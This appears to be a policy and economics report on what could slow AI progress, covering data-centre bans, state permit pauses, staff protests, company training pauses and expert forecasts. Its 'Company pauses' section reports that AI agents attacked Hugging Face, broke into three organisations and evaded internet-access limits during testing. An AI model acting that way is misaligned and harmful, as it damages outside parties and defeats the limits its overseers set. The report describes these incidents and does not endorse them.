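Others want to stop construction because they think AI itself is dangerous. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a halt for more than a year. When told in an interview that stopping all AI data centres would cause an immediate recession, he replied that companies should have considered this before investing so much in a technology that their own leaders say could be very dangerous (Tangermann, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Says He Wants to Stop AI Data Centers*).

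People who fear human extinction and people who fear higher electricity bills can vote for the same ban, and the election results can't show how many voters had each concern. This alliance makes bans more popular, but companies could divide it. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) reported in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that some developers already offer credits towards household electricity bills. If such offers satisfied the people who worry about bills, those who object to AI itself would have fewer allies in the next vote.

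### The delay from local refusals

The typical cap in the new rules is 25 MW, slightly less than Meta's Llama 3.1 405B cluster needed in 2024. A town with such a cap therefore can't host a site for frontier training, but the developer can build in another town. State laws also often protect projects that already have approval, and WVXU expected most permitted projects in Ohio to go ahead.

Votes sometimes stop projects that are late in planning. In June 2026, voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a data centre ban by 86% to 14%, blocking at least one project that was almost ready for construction, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026).

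Such cases were rare before November. Barkin and colleagues report that about 20 GW of planned US capacity was in areas with local restrictions in September, but only 1.5 GW of it faced delay. Most of the rest had legal protection or did not need the affected approval until after the restriction expired. SemiAnalysis expected the United States to add 62.2 GW in 2028, a pace at which 1.5 GW would take about nine days to build.

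Local rules are spreading quickly, though. *Before Breaking Ground*, a Federation of American Scientists guide for local governments, reviewed 42 ordinances and ballot measures on data centres, 33 of which passed in 2026. The sample was not exhaustive. If hundreds of towns adopted such rules, developers would find it harder to move elsewhere.

### Pauses by state governments

A state can delay far more construction than a town can, and Texas matters most because it accounts for almost 30% of the capacity due in 2028. In August 2026, ERCOT, which runs the Texas grid, stopped approving large new connections for data centres while it audited the requests. The requests totalled 474 GW, about five times the grid's peak demand, according to Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers*. The state's environmental regulator stopped issuing permits on 21 September, which also held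 up projects that planned to generate their own power.

The regulator resumed its reviews on 17 November, after eight weeks. ERCOT's pause was still in force, and its audit report was due by 10 December. The next governor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new moratorium from 19 January 2027 until the legislature passes protections for households and communities. If those protections took effect in September, the moratorium would last between seven and eight months.

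Other states have taken similar steps. New York introduced a pause in July, and the incoming governors of Ohio and Georgia have promised their own, according to Doan, Ford and Eckhouse in *AI data centre boom is set for upheaval*. Oregon stopped issuing certain air and water permits in October and plans to keep the pause in place until July 2027. Politicians from both parties want tighter rules. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, ordered the permit pause there. Barkin and colleagues found that, of 20 candidates for governor in states with a lot of planned capacity, nine wanted a pause and 11 wanted conditions, with each group split about evenly by party.

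UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the US capacity additions expected in 2028, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). The figure sounds more alarming than forecasts of actual delays. The table compares it with estimates from The Daily Upside's *The Lone Star State of Data Centers After Historic Texas Midterms*, from GLJ Research as quoted by Doan and colleagues, and from Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026). The table converts UBS's percentage into gigawatts using the SemiAnalysis forecast for 2028.

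| Estimate | What it covers | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| The Daily Upside | US projects at risk of delay from the permit pause of September 2026 | About 50 GW |
| UBS | Additions in 2028 at risk from possible pauses | About 19 GW |
| GLJ Research | Texas capacity exposed by Hinojosa's victory | About 13 GW |
| Rystad Energy | Expected delay if a new Texas pause lasts until September 2027 | About 3 GW |
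| Rystad Energy | Expected delay nationwide if Texas does not impose a new pause | About 1 GW |

The first three figures measure capacity that a pause might affect. A pause delays a project only if the project needs an approval while the pause is in force and can't wait until it ends without missing its opening date. Rystad calculated that 16% of the planned capacity it expected to open still needed approval. In Texas, 25 GW was already under construction, and another 4.6 GW had permits.

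Rystad also considered a case in which the pauses last another year. More than 10 GW would then open late, and US capacity at the end of 2029 would be about 170 GW instead of 177 GW. Rystad expected the US to add 121 GW over the four years from 2027, so the 7 GW shortfall equals about three months of construction at that rate. Most of the delayed capacity would open by the end of 2030.

Even if the whole 30% in UBS's estimate slipped past 2028, the setback to computing power would be modest. The US accounts for about 72% of new AI computing power, so the world would add about 22% less in 2028. If the stock would otherwise grow from 137 million to 345 million H100-equivalents that year, it would reach 300 million instead, less than two months behind. Several more years of such losses would cause a much longer delay.

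In August, before the election, UBS analysts thought opposition was unlikely to stop construction of US AI data centers, but that construction would have to change in response to concerns about electricity, water and land, according to Sina Finance's *瑞银：美国AI数据中心建设不会停摆* (2026).

Shortages of equipment and electricity have delayed far more projects than politics has. Sightline Climate, a research firm, expected 30% to 50% of the AI data centres planned for 2026 in the United States to be late or cancelled, mainly because of these shortages (Sims, 2026, *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*). Rystad expected slow construction alone to push more than 20 GW, nearly a third of the capacity due in 2027 and 2028, past its planned year. That is at least seven times as much as it expected a new Texas pause to delay.

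### Higher costs and construction elsewhere

The most lasting effect may be on costs. Virginia will require data centres that sign contracts from January 2027 to commit to 14 years of grid use and provide up to $1.5 million of collateral per megawatt. For a one-gigawatt site, the collateral could reach $1.5 billion, about 4% of the cost of building and equipping it. A neocloud that borrowed that much at 18% would pay $270 million a year in interest, raising its annual costs by about 2%. This should not stop a frontier developer, but it would discourage companies that reserve electricity before they have customers.

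Investment bank Jefferies also expected tighter Texas rules to raise costs more than they reduced capacity. The investment analyst Dan Ives was more pessimistic, predicting that companies would drop at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres planned in the United States (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*). But developers announce many projects they never build. Rystad expected only 121 GW of the 300 GW announced for 2027 to 2030 to open in those years, so many of the sites Ives expected companies to drop may never have been built anyway.

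Some construction will move elsewhere. GLJ Research expected Texas projects without power or permits to go to "Louisiana, Oklahoma or nowhere". Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said every hyperscaler was considering whether to build outside the United States. Moving a project takes time because the company must secure land and electricity again. GLJ Research thought that even projects that had power but lacked state environmental permits would lose 12 to 18 months if they stayed in Texas. A company preparing several sites can install its chips at whichever opens first, so its total computing power may be delayed much less than any single project.

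US data-centre capacity under construction still grew by 48% between December 2025 and June 2026, The National reported. Most of the statewide pauses came after that, so the figures for the first half of 2027 will be a better test of their effect.

### Open letters and refusals by staff

Objections to AI itself are more common among researchers than in the campaigns against data centres. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would greatly outperform people at essentially all mental work. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential researchers in modern AI, signed the statement.

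Such statements have not stopped any training. In March 2023, the same institute published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no leading developer announced such a pause.

Employees have more power over developers than outside signatories do, because a company can't easily replace its employees. In July 2026, employees of AI companies argued for restraint in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. A letter puts little pressure on a company unless the employees behind it are willing to stop working, and no frontier developer is known to have cancelled a training run because its staff refused to carry it out.

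Two earlier cases show what staff can achieve. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a protest against Project Maven, in which Google's AI analysed drone footage for the US military. Google let the contract expire, and the military continued the project with other companies. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within five days. Staff at a frontier developer can evidently force it to reverse a decision quickly, but most of OpenAI's staff wanted the company to carry on as before. Many also owned shares that would have lost value if it had collapsed.

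### Company pauses

Developers themselves imposed the longest interruptions in 2026, after their AI agents broke out of the limits set for them. The table draws on Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* and Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*.

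| Company | What it held back | How long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | The same attack |
| Anthropic | Its riskier training environments | Several weeks, announced on 31 August | Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests |
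| OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | From late September, with no end date announced | An agent in training had evaded limits on internet access |
| OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks |

A developer that pauses only some kinds of training for a few weeks loses a few weeks at most. OpenAI could still run experiments, design its next models and use its chips for other work. The August pauses overlapped, so adding their lengths would overstate the delay.

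The pause that began in September was broader, and OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. But it had released a newer model, GPT-6.2, by the end of November, so customers who had expected GPT-6.1 Astra in October waited at most about two months for its successor. The frontier as a whole probably moved back by less than two months, because the leading developers' pauses differed in timing and scope.

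Shelving the model may also have contributed to the stall in OpenAI's revenue that autumn, although the weak response to GPT-6.2 suggests that an earlier release might not have helped much. Companies that lose customers during a pause will be less willing to pause again.

It is hard to tell how far moral concerns drove these decisions, because a company whose agents attack other businesses also has to fear lawsuits, regulators and losing customers. The pauses are better evidence that accidents can interrupt training than that developers will stop over a danger that has not yet caused visible harm.

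### Withdrawn pledges and rivalry

Anthropic had weakened its commitment to pause a few months before these incidents. It had promised to stop developing more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that in February 2026 the company replaced this promise with a policy under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy therefore offers the least protection when developers are close together, which is when competition gives them the most reason to hurry.

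In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, which does not require any rival to slow down. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither promise amounts to a pause, although evaluators inside a company could make it easier to verify a future agreement to slow down.

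The federal government has not provided the missing coordination. President Donald Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and Fox 2 Detroit quoted him as saying that communities without data centres would become "backwards and poor". The new Democratic majorities in Congress can pass bills, but Trump can veto them until January 2029. Analysts quoted by The National expected gridlock and thought protection from data centres' electricity costs was more likely than sweeping change.

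Supporters of rapid construction often argue that restrictions help China. The Institute for Energy Research, an American advocacy group, goes further in *China, America’s Chief Competitor in AI, Is Using Data Centers to Sow Division in the U.S.*, citing 200 China-linked accounts on X and Chinese operators who used ChatGPT to produce comic strips blaming data centres for high electricity bills. This may show that China wants to encourage the opposition, but it is poor evidence that China created it. Residents can see their own electricity bills, and 200 accounts can hardly explain why 80% of voters in Trenton, Ohio, supported a ban.

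The rivalry with China is a more serious argument against a long American pause. Z.ai is only six to seven months behind the leaders in cybersecurity, so Chinese developers could overtake American ones during a pause longer than that. Their progress would probably slow too, however, because they would have no newer American models to copy.

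## Expert surveys and forecasts that rank the obstacles

Few researchers have compared the obstacles with one another. Surveys of AI experts mostly ask when AI will reach some level of ability, and the largest one ruled out most obstacles in advance. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answer was a 50% chance by 2047, but respondents had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so the forecast leaves out depressions and major wars.

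### Researchers' estimates of lost progress

One survey question compares the inputs to AI directly. Respondents imagined that one input had been scarcer over the past ten years and estimated how much less progress AI would have made. Each person considered three of the five inputs. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the survey, conducted in 2016 with 352 machine-learning researchers, and lists this question among its topics. The answers are in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

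| What respondents imagined | Median loss of progress | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| The cost of computing fell 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 50% | 64 |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% | 59 |
| Half as much funding | 40% | 68 |
| Half as much effort to build training datasets | 40% | 71 |
| Half as much researcher effort | 30% | 71 |

AI Impacts repeated almost all of its questions six years later, but the summary in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) has no results for this one. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that respondents again thought slower gains in cheap computing would have reduced progress the most. Researcher effort again ranked near the bottom. So did algorithms, which had previously tied for first. The answers for the five inputs were fairly close together, which Grace and colleagues took as evidence against the common view that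 cheap computing is the main driver of AI progress. Many people answered 0% or 100%, so some probably misunderstood the question.

The wording may have biased answers towards hardware. The 2016 questions came with sample answers, which were 75% and 20% for hardware, 50% and 20% for researchers, and only 20% for the other three inputs. The imagined cuts also differed in size. By the end of the decade, computing would have cost four times as much as it really did, while budgets would have been half as large.

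These answers conflict with the growth models. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a developer with half as much compute as another throughout, but the same fourfold yearly growth, is always six months behind, which is about 5% of its progress over ten years. The median researcher thought halving funding would reduce progress by 40%, or four years' worth. Respondents may have assumed that progress is roughly proportional to money, since one of the sample answers was based on a similar assumption about the number of researchers. They were also thinking about a decade in which most AI research was cheap and the number of people and ideas mattered more than at a frontier developer today.

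CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed AI researchers about their own projects and got a different ranking. More of them named talent than compute as an important factor in success, a priority for extra funding, and a limit on which projects they pursued. They also rejected projects for lack of data more often than for lack of compute. Most AI researchers never train a frontier model, so their needs are weak evidence of what limits the few companies that do.

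Moral objections could slow AI if they led researchers to refuse to work on it. The median estimate in the 2016 survey was that AI would have made 30% less progress if half of the researchers had not worked in the field. A refusal on that scale looks unlikely. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers in 2023 what pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current pace and 38% a faster one.

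### A forecast that multiplies ten probabilities

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) gave separate odds to several obstacles and arrived at a 0.4% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043. They wrote the paper for a contest whose organisers defined AGI as AI that can quickly learn nearly all valuable tasks and do them at roughly human cost or less. The judges' own estimates for 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%.

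They divided the path to AGI into ten steps and estimated the chance of each one, assuming the earlier steps had succeeded. Three steps concern inventions: the right algorithms (60%), a way for AI to learn faster than people do (40%), and cheap, capable robots (60%). The table lists the other seven. Its last column shows what the overall probability would be if the step in that row were certain to succeed.

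| Step | Estimated chance | Overall result if the step were certain |
|---|---|---|
| Running AGI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 2.50% |
| Industry builds enough chips and power plants | 46% | 0.87% |
| Regulation does not derail AGI | 70% | 0.57% |
| War does not derail it | 70% | 0.57% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay, for instance by warning people to slow down | 90% | 0.44% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.44% |
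| A severe depression does not derail it | 95% | 0.42% |

The ten numbers do multiply to 0.40%. The last five multiply to 38%, so even if all the technical steps succeeded, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would expect a 62% chance that something else delayed AGI past 2043. The cost of computing lowers their estimate more than those five obstacles together. If none of the five could happen, the result would rise only to 1.1%.

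War could also slow AI development, partly by reducing the supply of computing power. The main example given is a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, after which sanctions would shut down most of the world's production of AI chips.

Depression ranks last because the forecast counts only very rare events. It assumes one depression every 200 years, or a 10% chance in 20 years, and a 50% chance that such a depression would push AGI past 2043. Ordinary recessions are much more common. The US had five between 1976 and 2017, and at that rate the chance of at least one in 20 years is about 91%, though most would probably be too mild to matter on this timescale.

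The estimate also leaves out the risk that AI investment collapses without a depression. If such a collapse had a 50% chance of happening by 2043 and, if it happened, a 20% chance of delaying AGI past that date, it would be twice as great a risk as a depression. Including it would lower the overall result from 0.40% to 0.36%.

### Problems with multiplying the odds

Multiplying a long chain of probabilities tends to produce a small number. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and gave him about a 50% chance at each, or 2% overall. Trump won the nomination. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy, in which people list many stages, give each a moderate probability, and forget that success at one stage makes success at the next more likely.

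Suppose AGI is equally likely to be easy or hard to build, and building it requires five steps to succeed. Each step has a 90% chance of success if AGI is easy and a 10% chance if it is hard. The chance that all five succeed is then about 30%. Someone who doesn't know whether AGI is easy or hard would give each step 50%, but multiplying those five figures gives only about 3%. That is too low because success at the first step is strong evidence that AGI is easy, which makes the later steps more likely to succeed.

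Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection. They say their later estimates already assume a world on its way to AGI, where companies build chip factories much faster than today but governments are also more likely to regulate AI or go to war over it. They also say they kept the steps general enough to cover different routes to AGI. This is the right way to use the method, but nobody can check whether they adjusted their estimates enough. Their ten estimates have a geometric mean of about 58%. A mean of 79% would give an overall probability of 10%, the low end of the judges' range.

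The 16% for the cost of running AGI has the most influence and is based on a comparison with the human brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that a brain performs between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ operations per second. An H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, so matching a brain would cost between $200,000 and $2 million an hour. They accept that AGI might need 10,000 times less computing than a brain, which would cut the cost to between $20 and $200 an hour.

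Experience since 2023 suggests that useful AI may need much less computing than a brain. In Epoch AI's example, a rack of 72 chips could run a trillion-parameter model for hundreds of customers at once. That model isn't capable enough to do nearly all human work, so the example doesn't refute the estimate, but it casts doubt on using the brain to predict costs.

The estimate also doesn't rank obstacles by how long they would delay AI, because it covers only whether AGI arrives by 2043. A one-year delay wouldn't change the result if AGI were otherwise due in 2035, but it would make AGI miss the deadline if it were otherwise due in December 2042.

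### Expert judgements without odds

Two reports identify the most important obstacles without giving probabilities. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, examines whether AI that can replace most human labour would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast. They consider objections such as regulation and production bottlenecks and find most objections unlikely to be decisive, but they leave open how strongly governments would regulate AI and how much physical bottlenecks would limit production. They study economic growth after AI can do most work, so the obstacles they discuss need not slow the development of AI itself. For example, models could keep improving while factories took years to build.

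In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI assumes that past trends will continue unless there is a clear reason for them to stop. It names investor sentiment, regulation, supply bottlenecks and automated research as possible causes of a break in the trend, but does not say which is most likely. It found no single compelling argument that progress would stop before 2030.

Events since that report suggest that investor sentiment is the larger danger. Chip supply kept growing quickly through the 2026 memory shortage. Epoch AI had assumed that AI companies' revenue would triple each year, which in its view was enough to justify much larger investments. But share prices fell further after OpenAI's revenue stalled for only two months.

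In the AI Futures Model, automated coding arrives about nine years later if compute growth ends in 2027, but little more than one year later if it ends in 2029. If an obstacle's effect depends this much on its timing, no single ranking of obstacles can hold for every year.

### Delays on a common scale

We can compare some obstacles by asking how far each would set back the world's stock of AI computing power. The calculation below is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that the stock would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, in which case

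$$\text{delay in years} = \frac{\ln(\text{planned stock} \div \text{actual stock})}{\ln 2.5}$$

If the stock of compute is 1 at the start of a year, companies plan to add 1.5 during the year. Losing 30% of those additions would leave a stock of 2.05 instead of 2.5, a delay of 0.22 years, or 2.6 months. If AI capability improves in proportion to the growth of compute, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model, it would eventually fall behind by about the same amount of time.

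| Disruption | Delay when it ends | Delay one year later if additions return to the original schedule |
|---|---|---|
| The US loses 30% of one year's additions | 1.8 months | 0.7 months |
| Chips cost 30% more for a year and budgets do not rise to match | 2.0 months | 0.7 months |
| The world loses 30% of one year's additions | 2.6 months | 1.0 month |
| Spending stays flat for a year while chips become 30% more cost-effective | 4.4 months | 1.6 months |
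| Nobody adds compute for one year | 12 months | 3.6 months |
| Nobody adds compute for two years | 24 months | 5.4 months |

The first row uses the 30% of US additions that UBS thought pauses could put at risk. In every row, the delay stays at the figure in the middle column if the stock resumes 2.5-fold growth from its lower level instead of catching up. Catching up is realistic when a few sites open late and their chips are waiting. After a two-year freeze, catching up would require adding more than nine times the existing stock in a single year. A two-year freeze would therefore cause a delay of close to two years, unless chipmakers had kept expanding and storing their output.

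A ban on large training runs might delay AI development by less time than the ban lasts, because developers would still have their chips and could use them for experiments during the ban and for a larger run afterwards.

An investment bust could cause a delay that keeps growing after the bust ends. If AI spending fell as fast as it had risen, companies would buy 94% as much new computing power in the first year as at the peak and 76% as much in the second. The delay would be about 15 months at the end of those two years. It would reach 21 months a year later, even if purchases grew 2.5-fold that year, because purchases would be growing from a much lower level.

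Smaller obstacles also cause longer delays if they recur. If local opposition blocked 30% of planned additions every year, the delay would level off at just under five months, provided companies kept to their original plans elsewhere. If they also scaled back their plans in proportion to their smaller stock, the delay would grow by 2.6 months every year.

Ranking obstacles by size can give a different order from ranking them by likelihood. If the 2.6-month delay had a 60% chance of happening and the two-year freeze had a 10% chance (both invented figures), the expected delays would be 1.6 and 2.4 months, so the freeze would matter more despite being one-sixth as likely.

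These figures describe the world's stock of chips. The leading developers could lose less if they outbid others for chips, or more if the obstacle affected them in particular, as a collapse in OpenAI's funding would.

### How well experts have forecast before

AI researchers have often misjudged AI progress, expecting some achievements too late and others too early. In 2016, the median respondent expected AI to take about 34 years to match the best students in the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition. In November 2025, DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human score was 90. Researchers also expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker within about six years, but seven years later they still thought this had yet to happen.

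Researchers' forecasts of when machines will outperform people at every task have moved both later and earlier. According to *Forecasting AI Progress*, a group of researchers surveyed in both 2016 and 2019 moved the date by which they saw a 50% chance of this from 2062 to 2076, even though the 2019 respondents expected many milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016. In AI Impacts' surveys, the date moved earlier, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

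Small changes in wording can have even larger effects. In the 2023 survey, people asked to name the year when the chance would reach 50% gave a date 17 years away, while the answers of people asked to estimate the chance by certain years put that date 34 years away. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date moved from 2047 to 2116. One possible reason they give is that the question about occupations did not ask people to assume that science would continue undisturbed. If that were the main reason, researchers would be expecting enormous delays from wars, depressions or bans, but Grace and colleagues offer several other explanations and don't know which is right.

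Rankings of inputs are harder to check than these dates because nobody can rerun a decade with half the funding. Grace and colleagues also point out that AI researchers may know little about non-technical factors that affect AI. A machine-learning researcher can judge how having fewer chips would affect an experiment but has no special insight into how voters or lenders will behave.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) identifies the most important weakness of expert surveys as experts' lack of any record of predicting AGI. It also describes how much experts disagree. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous math problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave a chance of 81% and another quarter gave 30%.

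People with good forecasting records have struggled with this subject too. In 2022, the institute ran a tournament that included superforecasters, who had done unusually well in earlier contests. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compared some of the tournament's forecasts with later estimates. The amount of computing a dollar could buy was already outside the forecasters' 90% range, and their forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was also wrong. Both numbers are needed to judge when training costs will become an obstacle.
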